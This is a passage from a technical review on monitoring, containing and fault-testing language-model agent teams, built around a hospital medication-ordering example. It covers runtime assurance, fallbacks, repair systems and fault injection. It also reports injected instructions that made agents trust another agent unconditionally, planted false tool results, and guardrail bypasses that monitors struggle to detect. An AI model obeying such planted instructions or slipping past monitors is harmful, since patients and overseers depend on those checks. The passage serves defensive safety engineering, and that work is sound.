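A small sample can make an estimate very imprecise. Suppose the pharmacist missed 2 of 20 planted conflicts. The best estimate of the miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. With the Checker missing 95% of conflicts, the probability of harm could be from about 1% to 27%.

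Laplace's rule doesn't help much with very rare events. If a barrier never fails in 300 tests, the rule gives a failure rate of 1 in 302. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, that estimate is about 330 times too high. Hartsell and colleagues could rely on simple counts because their simulated car crashed often. They acknowledge that a mature system causes harm mainly through rare combinations of conditions, which random tests seldom produce. They suggest concentrating tests on dangerous conditions. Engineers would then have to correct the results, because those conditions would be more common in the tests than in real use.

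A wrong assumption about shared causes can be just as damaging. In the medication example, it changes the result by a factor of 45 (0.018 versus 0.81), and no amount of data on the Checker's average performance would reveal the mistake.

### When to assume the worst

Fortunately, the hospital often doesn't need an accurate probability. It should hold an order if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of harm, L is how bad the harm would be and C is the cost of holding the order. If a death is 100,000 times as bad as a short delay (an illustrative figure), holding the order is right whenever p is above 0.00001. Every estimate for the amoxicillin order is far above that, so the decision is the same whether p is 0.018 or 0.81. A worst-case analysis, which asks only whether lethal harm is possible, gets to the same answer with less data and no false precision.

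Judging by the worst case works less well when waiting is also dangerous. If the patient has sepsis, delaying the antibiotic could also be fatal, so the worst case is death either way. The decision then depends on which death is more likely, and even a rough probability is useful. The pharmacist may be able to settle the question faster by opening the original record.

Worst-case analysis can also produce too many alarms, because a language-model agent could conceivably turn almost any error into a dangerous order. The hospital could limit this analysis to errors that a fixed rule already rates as potentially lethal. For other errors, rough probabilities can help the pharmacist decide which alarm to look at first.

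## Stopping or containing a dangerous error

A correct alarm about the amoxicillin order protects the patient only if someone or something stops the order before dispatch. Researchers have studied this step less than detection. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) found that most studies of safety monitors for these functions focus on detecting errors. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes recovery as the remaining challenge for language-model agents. Aviation has a more developed approach called runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor switches control from an untrusted system to a simpler, safe one before the system reaches a hazard.

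### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. A small verified guard lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

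There is often no test for whether a steering command is correct, so a Simplex monitor checks only whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system stable after the command. If that is in doubt, the monitor rejects the command; otherwise the complex controller stays in charge. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler backup controller can handle. The backup uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747.

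*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. An aircraft flying straight at a cliff is in an admissible state until it hits, but it stops being recoverable some seconds earlier.

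Let h be the safety margin, which is positive in recoverable states, and let λ be the most it can shrink before the next check. The monitor switches to the fallback if

h < λ

and returns control only once h > mλ, where m is greater than 1. The gap between the two limits stops the system from switching rapidly back and forth.

The aviation industry's version is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind it. Wherever the untrusted function operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a fallback must be able to keep the larger system safe. If either is missing, engineers must build it or forbid operation under those conditions. The monitor and the fallback must also meet the safety level that the untrusted function would otherwise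 have needed. A separate component checks any untrusted data before the monitor uses it.

The standard allows a human to be the fallback. In a hospital, that works only if the human can respond in time.

### Fallbacks for agents

In the aircraft ground-collision system that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes, the fallback is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. A team of agents has no single equivalent, but it has four simple options:

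| Fallback | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the action | The action hasn't taken effect and can wait | The patient urgently needs the drug |
| Ask a human | Someone can answer before the deadline | Nobody is free, or the person sees only the faulty summary |
| Switch the agents to read-only | They can still gather useful information | A dangerous order is already live |
| Undo the action | A reversal exists, and the other system confirms it | The patient has taken the drug |

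*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a supervising component that blocks an action if data are missing or the evidence conflicts, gives a short explanation and passes the case to a human.

Undoing an action is the least dependable option because a cancellation is a new action that can itself fail. Wang and colleagues describe a recovery tool that records a compensating action for every change to an outside system, but it works only if those compensating actions exist and succeed. They also warn against retrying blindly after an unclear response. If the pharmacy software doesn't respond to the Orderer, the order may already be live, and a second attempt could create a duplicate. The system should treat the order's status as unknown until it can check the pharmacy's records. Restoring a saved run can also duplicate orders unless the saved copy records which ones have already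 gone out.

### A safe region without physics

A flight computer can calculate from speed and height whether an aircraft can still climb clear of the ground. No equivalent calculation exists for a prescription, so a monitor for agents must instead use rules about the trace and the time left to act.

In *Soteria* (2026), a program checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. It adds the proposed call to the trace of earlier calls, and if the longer trace would break a rule, it blocks the call and the agent has to choose another action. The safe region is the set of traces that satisfy every rule. In the hospital, the rules would be the conditions from the hazard analysis, including the one that compares the drug with the allergy field.

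The monitor has to use the original record for that comparison. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a self-driving car whose guard relies on the same model of the road as the main system. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the guard can't protect that pedestrian. Likewise, a monitor that relied on the Reader's summary would approve the amoxicillin.

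Rules of this kind show whether a state is admissible, but not whether it is recoverable. For that, the hospital can use time as the margin:

h = T − f

where T is the time until the action becomes irreversible and f is the time the fallback needs. For the medication order it is safer to count dispatch as the irreversible point, even though a nurse might still catch the drug on the ward. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, flag irreversible steps in an agent's plan before any tool runs, which would let a monitor check that a fallback is ready first.

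These substitutes lose the mathematical guarantee. *ADMITBench* (2026), in which an independent evaluator accepts or rejects a language model's proposals, explicitly does not claim the guarantees of a verified runtime-assurance system. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such methods to language-model agents as an open question. At best, the hospital could guarantee that no drug goes out that conflicts with the allergy field, as long as the hold works, but this would not cover allergies that nobody recorded.

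### The time budget

Suppose the monitor needs 30 seconds to detect and rate an error. The pharmacist who reviews alarms responds in six minutes by day and 25 minutes at night, when one person covers several wards. A colleague who doesn't see the alarm dispatches orders on schedule, ten minutes after submission. These times are illustrative.

| Minutes after submission | Day, human only | Night, human only | Night, automatic hold |
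|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises the alarm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, and software holds the order |
| Reviewer responds | 6.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Dispatch | Reviewer stops it | 10 | Hold prevents it |
| Margin when the alarm sounds | 9.5 − 6 = 3.5 | 9.5 − 25 = −15.5 | Just under 9.5 |

If a human is the only fallback, the state is already unrecoverable by the time the alarm sounds at night. A faster monitor wouldn't solve this, because the reviewer would arrive 15 minutes too late even if the alarm were instant. If the monitor caught the omission in the Reader's summary, two minutes before submission, the reviewer would still be more than 13 minutes late. An automatic hold takes only seconds, so it works at any hour.

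The hold is useful by day as well. A typical response takes six minutes, but if one in ten took longer than nine and a half, then without the hold one in ten dangerous orders would go out. A mistaken hold also does very little harm by day. If the reviewer lifts it after six and a half minutes, the drug still leaves on time. At night, the same mistake delays the drug by at least 15.5 minutes.

The hospital also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. If the hold expires, a dangerous order could still go out, but if it never expires, a patient could wait all night for a harmless drug. For a potentially lethal conflict, the hold should stay in place until a person lifts it, and an unanswered alarm should go to someone else, such as the doctor on the ward. The software should also check that the pharmacy system has confirmed the hold. If no confirmation arrives within a few seconds, the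 software can alert the dispatching pharmacist directly.

### How sure the monitor must be

Let p be the probability that letting the order through would cause the harm. Let F be the cost of a false stop and M the cost of a miss. Stopping the order has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and letting it through has an expected cost of pM. Stopping is therefore better if

pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

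p > F / (F + M)

The simpler rule p × L > C counts the delay from every hold, while this one counts only the delay from unnecessary holds. The two rules lead to almost the same decisions when a miss is far worse than a delay.

In the table, a short delay to a routine order costs 1 (all costs are illustrative):

| Suspected error | False stop, F | Miss, M | Stop if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong billing code | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
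| Penicillin allergy, routine infection | 1 | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Penicillin allergy, sepsis | 20,000 | 100,000 | 17% |

A billing error can usually go through, because correcting it tomorrow does less harm than a delay today. For the suspected allergy, very slight evidence is enough to justify stopping, unless the patient has sepsis. A delay could then be fatal, so the monitor needs stronger evidence, such as an entry in the allergy field.

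If the software applied a threshold of 0.001% literally, it would hold almost every order, because no monitor can show that the risk is lower than that. The formula also treats each hold as a separate decision, but the same reviewer has to check all the held orders. If the software holds 1,000 orders overnight, a false stop also delays the orders behind it in the queue, some of them urgent, so F is much more than 1. The hospital should include that delay in F, or hold orders automatically only when a fixed rule has found a conflict.

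### What changes in a team

Stopping one agent can block others that depend on it. If the monitor shuts down the Checker because of one bad approval, every other patient's order waits to be checked, including the urgent ones. It is better to hold only the affected order and leave the Checker running, unless the fault affects all its work. The other agents also need to be notified of the hold. Otherwise, the Orderer may treat the missing confirmation as a network problem and resubmit the order, or the Planner may create a new version with a different hash.

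Fallbacks that are safe on their own can also cause harm together. Suppose the Planner is switching a patient from one antibiotic to another. One monitor holds the new order because of a possible allergy, while another cancels the old order because the two drugs mustn't overlap. The patient is then left with no antibiotic, which is hazard H-2.

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues deal with such conflicts by dividing a shared limit in advance. Suppose two agents can each order paracetamol for the same patient, and the total mustn't exceed an illustrative limit of 4 grams a day. Each agent may then order at most 2 grams. Both can act without consulting each other, even if one is running normally and the other has switched to its fallback. However, the split forbids some safe combinations, such as 3 grams from one agent and 1 gram from the other. The researchers proved that their version keeps the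 whole team safe if the team starts in a recoverable state and every agent follows the scheme. They tested it on simulated flocks, ground vehicles and a small power grid.

The proof relies on mathematical models of how the agents move and accurate information about nearby agents. Neither is available for a Planner that works from a faulty summary. Some rules, such as "the patient must have at least one live antibiotic order", also can't be split into two halves that separate monitors enforce independently.

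One remedy is to state what each agent depends on. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses contracts in which a component guarantees something as long as certain assumptions hold. The Checker could guarantee that it passes no conflicting drug, assuming its allergy list is complete. If the Reader falls back to "allergies unknown", that assumption no longer holds, and the Checker has to stop approving drugs too.

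When a rule can't be split, one component has to choose the response for the whole team. F3269 likewise requires a single, unambiguous choice when several monitors recommend different fallbacks, but leaves the order of priority to the designer. Nagarajan and colleagues say this problem needs more research.

The bad information may also have spread by the time the monitor acts. Even if the monitor holds the amoxicillin order, the faulty summary is still in the Planner's context, and the harness has saved a copy for the next prescription. The monitor has to find every input that contained the summary, block further use of the summary, and restart the affected agents from a corrected version. If a letter repeating "no known allergies" has already gone to the family doctor, someone has to send a correction.

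### Repairing a run automatically

A hold prevents harm but doesn't treat the infection. Some systems therefore try to repair the run.

#### AgentTether

When a run fails, *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two anomaly detectors to pick out suspicious steps and a language model to work backwards from these to the likely cause. It then adds short instructions to the agent's prompt and runs the task again, up to three times. During each new attempt, it can add reminders if the agent starts to drift from the instructions.

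They tested this on 261 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, using Qwen3.7-max as the agent. The table shows how many of the 123 tasks that failed at first later succeeded:

| Method | Retail (26) | Airline (14) | Banking (83) | All (123) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without advice | 23 | 8 | 22 | 53 (43%) |
| Retry after the agent's own reflection | 23 | 10 | 22 | 55 (45%) |
| AgentTether, instructions only | 24 | 11 | 39 | 74 (60%) |
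| AgentTether, instructions and reminders | 25 | 11 | 49 | 85 (69%) |

With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the full system repaired 56 of 86 failed banking tasks, or 65%.

The reminders help because agents gradually stop following the instructions. In 173 new attempts without reminders, 99% of agents followed the instructions at the start, 71% still did by the fifth tool call, and fewer than half did by about the thirteenth. On the banking tasks, adding reminders repaired 13 runs that instructions alone had not, but failed to repair three that instructions alone had. Agents in those three runs received an average of 29 reminders each, compared with 11 in the 13 repaired runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings around a necessary action can make an agent change its plan instead of taking the action.

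The 69% doesn't show how AgentTether would perform on live orders, because the benchmark identified the failed runs and signalled when a repair had succeeded. AgentTether was therefore never in a position to break a run that was working. Repairs averaged about 16 minutes per task, longer than the hospital has before dispatch. Zhao and colleagues leave teams of agents to future work.

#### ResonAct

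ResonAct, the IBM system that detects failures from simple activity metrics, works on teams of agents and intervenes during the run. When a problem persists, a language model interprets the evidence and proposes a remedy, such as using another tool or limiting retries. ResonAct can instead choose the remedy from a fixed table, which lists a predefined, bounded action for each recognised type of failure. It also uses this table if the language model is unavailable or gives no usable answer. In both cases, ResonAct adds the guidance to an agent's prompt before the agent's next call, so it never interrupts an agent in the middle of an answer.

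Chintada and colleagues report that ResonAct raised completion on the sales tasks from 81% to 88% with one model and from 74% to 84% with the other. On AppWorld, completion rose from 2% to 7% and from 11% to 16%. Between 10% and 47% of the failed runs it detected went on to succeed. Average running time rose by at most 14%.

Some of these gains may come from the retry itself, since the comparison had no group that retried without guidance. In AgentTether's tests, unguided retries repaired 43% of failures. Chintada and colleagues also don't report separate results for the language model and the fixed table, so the experiment can't show which is better.

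#### Why repair helps some runs and ruins others

ResonAct flagged about half of the healthy sales runs, yet overall completion went up. This seems to conflict with the results of Vasudev and colleagues, whose interventions made one agent much less successful. Timing may explain part of the difference, because all the lost successes in their question-answering tests came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. ResonAct waits for a problem to persist, so it probably makes fewer such early interventions.

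Better prediction wouldn't have helped much in the researchers' tests. One agent succeeded on 57% of questions when left alone and on 51% when a trained model chose when to intervene. Intervening equally often without the model gave 49%, so most of the drop came from the interruptions themselves. The researchers recommend first running 50 to 100 tasks with and without any planned intervention, to measure how many runs it rescues and how many it ruins.

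Holding an order doesn't change the agents' inputs or reasoning, so a mistaken hold delays a correct prescription but can't make it wrong.

### Language models, fixed responses or people

The best argument for letting a language model make repairs is that fixed responses cover only the problems somebody anticipated. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the possible failures of language-model agents are too open-ended to list at design time. Fixed responses also mostly stop actions without correcting the error. If the amoxicillin order is put on hold at night, the patient goes untreated for at least 25 minutes. A language model might instead tell the Reader to redo the summary and have a suitable order ready in two minutes.

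Those who prefer fixed responses can reply that engineers can test a hold thoroughly, but can't test everything a language model might write. A model that rewrites a prescription is also prescribing, and it may have the same blind spots as the Planner. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand AI components well enough for strong assurance, so they want simple, conventionally engineered guards around them. In Sha's hospital example of this approach, patients can press a button for more morphine after surgery, and the pump has to be safe however often they press it.

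A human reviewer can do things that neither can, such as asking the patient about the allergy, and can take responsibility for the decision. But people are slow at night and get into the habit of dismissing alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that simple guards, too, can intervene crudely and too often.

The disagreement matters most when a repair can take effect without another check. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear power stations already combine flexible and simple protection. A limitation system first keeps the plant, where it can, within safe bounds while it keeps running, and a highly assured shutdown system takes over if that fails. The limitation system doesn't have to be perfect, because its purpose is to make shutdowns rare.

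*AIR* (2026) applies a similar mixture to agents. A rule triggers the response, and the agent uses its tools to contain the problem and restore a safe state. The system then has the agent write a new rule to prevent a repeat. In a hospital, a person should approve that rule before it takes effect, since a badly written one could block harmless orders for every patient.

For the medication team, a fixed rule should place the hold on an order, and only a person should lift it. Meanwhile, a language model can work on a replacement, because the new order has to pass the same checks against the original record as any other. If the Orderer submitted the amoxicillin order at 14:02, a reviewer who got to it as late as 14:27 would find it still on hold, shown next to the allergy entry, with a checked order for doxycycline ready to approve.

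## Testing the monitor

Engineers test a monitor with fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a known fault and checking whether the monitor detects it. A hospital can't wait for errors with real patients to show whether its monitor works, because dangerous errors are rare and the first one the monitor misses could be fatal.

### The procedure

The faults to inject come from the hazard analysis. For H-1, a live order that could injure the patient, they include a dropped allergy, a failed interaction lookup that returns an empty list, and a dose that changes after approval. The list should also include faults that are hard to detect, such as the bypassed guardrails that Zhang, Li and colleagues found almost undetectable from a single trace.

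The tests should run on a copy of the system connected to a fake pharmacy. The tracing tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues can inject faults into messages between agents, model calls and tool calls. It records matching traces with and without the fault, but engineers have to compare the traces themselves.

To imitate the dropped allergy, a program deletes the allergy from the Reader's summary. It has to do this before the harness hashes the summary. Otherwise, a monitor that compares hashes will raise an alarm that a real omission would never trigger.

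The tester then has to confirm that the fault took effect. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scheduled 16,200 faults in messages between agents, but 318 never occurred because the run ended first. They left those runs out of the results because there was no fault to detect. In the medication team, the tester should read the complete inputs of the Planner and the Checker to check that the allergy information didn't reach them by another route.

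It also matters when evidence of the fault became available. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted false information in tool results, for example by having an airline system report a booking change that it hadn't made. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and contradicting evidence appeared. In 27 of them, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the information. A monitor that reads only the trace could hardly have raised a justified alarm before the evidence appeared. For the dropped allergy, timing can start when the Reader finishes its summary, as long as the monitor can read the original record.

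Each faulty run needs a matching clean run with the same patient, models and software. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm in 45 of 100 faulty runs and in 40 of the 100 matching clean runs (illustrative figures). Most of those 45 alarms would probably have occurred without the fault. Zhou and colleagues also sent their clean runs through the injection software, which passed the messages on unchanged, so the software couldn't cause any difference between the faulty and clean runs. To compare two monitors, the hospital should test both on the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this for recovery methods by reusing random seeds.

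Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, a draft test procedure, measures detection, delay and false alarms separately. The medication monitor needs five scores:

| Score | Runs counted | Right result for the dropped allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Runs where the fault took effect | An alarm about the missing allergy |
| False alarms | Clean runs | No alarm |
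| Location | Runs with a detected fault | The Reader's summary |
| Severity rating | Runs with a detected fault | Potentially lethal |
| Time to alarm | Runs with a detected fault | Early enough to hold the order |

A single combined score could hide a serious weakness, such as correct alarms that come too late or get lost among false ones.

### Which designs tolerate which faults

Fault injection can also show which faults the agents handle on their own, so the hospital can concentrate on the others. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three systems. Four types corrupt the instructions, for example by telling one agent to trust another unconditionally. Eight alter an agent's output, memory or tool calls, for example by removing essential information or inventing a fact. The other three repeat messages, return them to the sender or deliver them to the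 wrong agents.

The three systems were MetaGPT, whose agents write code in a fixed sequence; Table-Critic, in which agents criticise and refine answers to questions about tables; and Camel, in which two agents work together on a simulated shopping website. Each ran on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3. The robustness score is the share of tasks that a system completed without the fault and still completed with it.

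When the fault removed essential information, MetaGPT scored over 90%, because later agents could find it in a shared pool of messages. Camel has no such pool and scored about 67%. When the fault made a plan impossible to carry out, MetaGPT scored only 44–56%, while Table-Critic's cycle of criticism and revision kept it above 89%. MetaGPT scored over 93% on faults in message delivery, which ordinary code filtered out. The other two had no separate message system in which to test these faults.

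The instruction to trust another agent unconditionally reduced the scores of MetaGPT and Camel to 0%. Table-Critic scored 71% with DeepSeek-V3 but 6% with GPT-5, because GPT-5 usually obeyed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the answer anyway. A more capable model can therefore make a team less robust.

Jia and colleagues attribute many of the other differences to the systems' designs, but each system also did a different kind of task. Zhou and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving the same 100 tasks to three designs built with the same framework. In two designs, the worker's findings reached the final decision by a single path. The third also sent a copy directly to the deciding agent. When the message with the findings was lost, the third design succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the others. When the fault occurred before the paths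 divided, the advantage was less than one percentage point. Likewise, a second copy of the faulty summary wouldn't help the Checker.

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from trusted information. They gave a Claude agent a chain of calculations and injected each of five faults 30 times. The agent always recovered from a failed tool by doing the calculation itself, and it recovered from an ambiguous instruction in 30% of runs. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting results or an action taken too early, and retrying didn't help because the fault was still there. The test's design partly explains these failures, since each calculation uses the previous result. The test also used a single agent that simulated a team.

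In a further experiment, a model repaired 67% of the hidden errors when it received a trusted copy of the earlier result, and 8% when it did not. A test of the medication monitor should therefore give it only the information it will have in operation. If the tester provides the original record but the live monitor receives only the summary, the test result will be far better than the monitor's performance in operation.

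### Scoring by severity

Suppose the hospital injects 1,000 faults (illustrative figures):

| Severity | Injected | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a wrong billing code | 700 | 700 | 100% |
| Serious, such as a delayed routine drug | 250 | 250 | 100% |
| Potentially lethal, such as a dropped allergy | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| **All faults** | **1,000** | **950** | **95%** |

The monitor detects 95% of the injected faults but none of the potentially lethal ones. The overall detection rate also depends on how many faults of each class the tester injected, so the same monitor would have scored zero if all 1,000 had been potentially lethal.

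A monitor can easily have this weakness, because dangerous faults may be harder to see than harmless ones. Among the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records, 76% of those caused by partly missing content gave no immediate sign of trouble, while those in which the final message with the findings never arrived always gave a sign. In one run, a verifier accepted a correctly formatted message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. Similarly, the medication team would probably stop if the summary were missing, but not if it only left out the allergy.

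The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends test sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. The hospital should also report how often the monitor underrated the severity of a potentially lethal fault, since staff might then leave the alarm until the next day.

### How many tests are enough

If a monitor misses a share p of faults, the probability that it misses none in n independent tests is

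(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. A monitor that misses 1% of faults would therefore have a perfect result in about 5% of such tests, and a worse monitor would have one less often. So after 300 tests without a miss, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. The limit is roughly 3/n:

| Independent tests without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
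|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a monitor misses a tenth as many faults takes about ten times as many tests. If the monitor missed one fault during testing, the hospital would need about 470 tests to get the same 1% limit. These numbers apply to each severity class separately, so even if the monitor in the example had caught all 50 potentially lethal faults, its miss rate for that class could still be almost 6%.

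The tests must also be independent. Suppose the hospital writes 30 cases and rewords each one ten times. If a case depends on recognizing that a certain brand-name drug is a penicillin, the monitor will probably catch all ten versions or miss all ten. The 300 tests then provide little more information than 30, so the upper limit is closer to 10% than to 1%. Repeating the same run causes the same problem. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination three times, but treated all the runs of a task as a group when they calculated the uncertainty.

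### Injected faults and natural ones

A monitor can do well on injected faults and badly on real ones. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that learn normal behaviour from healthy runs. Across nine sets of live-agent runs, the main monitor caught 48% to 100% of injected loops but at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document.

Dubey then collected 30 runs without injected faults, of which 11 failed. The agent stopped without finishing in seven, invented figures in three and gave an unsupported answer in one. The monitors were no better than chance at distinguishing these failures from healthy runs, and they caught only one of the three runs with invented figures. A simple check for an unfinished last step caught all seven early stops. The sample is small, and these runs used a more random setting than the ones the monitors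 were trained on, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

The hospital should therefore add natural errors to its tests. Pharmacists could review a random sample of ordinary runs, including those that raised no alarm. Engineers could also give the Reader unusually long records until it omits allergies on its own.

Engineers can't use the same cases to design the monitor and to run its final test. Dubey wrote simple checks after looking at failed runs, and they caught 60% of the failures in those runs. On new runs they caught 54%, still with no false alarms.

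### Shared blind spots

A monitor built on the same model as the agents may miss the mistakes they make, and fault injection can hide this. Suppose the record contains the note "rash after amoxicillin as a child", and the Reader leaves it out because the model classes it as irrelevant. A monitor based on the same model may do the same. But if a program deletes a clear entry such as "penicillin: anaphylaxis", the monitor will probably flag the omission, because the model wouldn't class that entry as irrelevant. The test would then overstate how well the monitor catches the Reader's own mistakes. A better test would collect summaries in which the Reader itself dropped an allergy, then give them to monitors built on the same model and on different ones.

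The same concern applies to a model that writes the test faults. Jia and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write many of their faults, and GPT-5 both to run some of the agents and to classify how the agents responded. The classifications agreed closely with human ones, but that agreement doesn't show whether the faults resembled real mistakes.

Combining different kinds of monitor can help. In Dubey's tests, a language-model judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted content. A statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted-content cases in the same set of runs.

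The hospital still shouldn't multiply the monitors' miss rates, because Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing can't feasibly prove that two systems fail independently. It is better to test the two monitors together and count the faults that both miss. If they both miss no faults in 300 tests, the upper limit on the pair's miss rate is still about 1%.

### Repeating the tests after a change

The hospital's test results apply only to the system it tested. When Dubey moved a monitor from agents running on a Qwen model to agents running on a Llama model, with the same tasks, the monitor did no better than chance and raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. It worked well again after it was recalibrated on the Llama agents. The reasoning of Han's diagnoser was also less reliable on logs from a system that other people had built.

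The National Academies warn that small changes to data, settings or the surroundings can have very large effects, so the hospital should repeat the tests whenever it changes a prompt, a model or a tool. A fixed set of cases makes the results comparable over time, and some new cases each round help show whether engineers have merely tuned the monitor to the old ones.

### Using the results in a safety argument

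An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The hospital might claim that the monitor and the automatic hold stop at least 99% of orders that conflict with a recorded allergy. Its evidence could be 300 independent tests in which the monitor detected every conflict and the software held every order before dispatch.

The argument also requires evidence that the injected faults resemble real ones in the ways that matter, and that the hospital is still using the versions it tested. Software records can establish which versions are in use, but deciding whether the faults are realistic enough requires judgment and a comparison with natural errors.

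Even then, a 1% miss rate may not be low enough. If 5.75 dangerous orders go live each day, as in the earlier illustration, the monitor would miss about 21 a year, and only the pharmacist could still catch them before dispatch.

Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours, roughly what passenger aircraft need, would take around 115,000 years of failure-free testing. As a rule of thumb, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has about an even chance of running for another n without one. If engineers have examined the design in detail and are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same test can support a prediction about ten times as long. Engineers could reach that confidence in a short program that compares the drug with the allergy field, but not in a language-model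 monitor, because nobody understands such a monitor well enough.

Nor can the tests show anything about a hazard that nobody put on the list.

Once the system is in use, the hospital can check whether the argument's assumptions still hold. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which track small departures from expected behaviour before they cause harm. For a self-driving car, one indicator is how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian. For the medication team, it could be the share of summaries that omit a recorded allergy, even when the Planner happened to choose a safe drug. If that share rises sharply after a model update, the hospital should repeat the tests even if no patient has been harmed.
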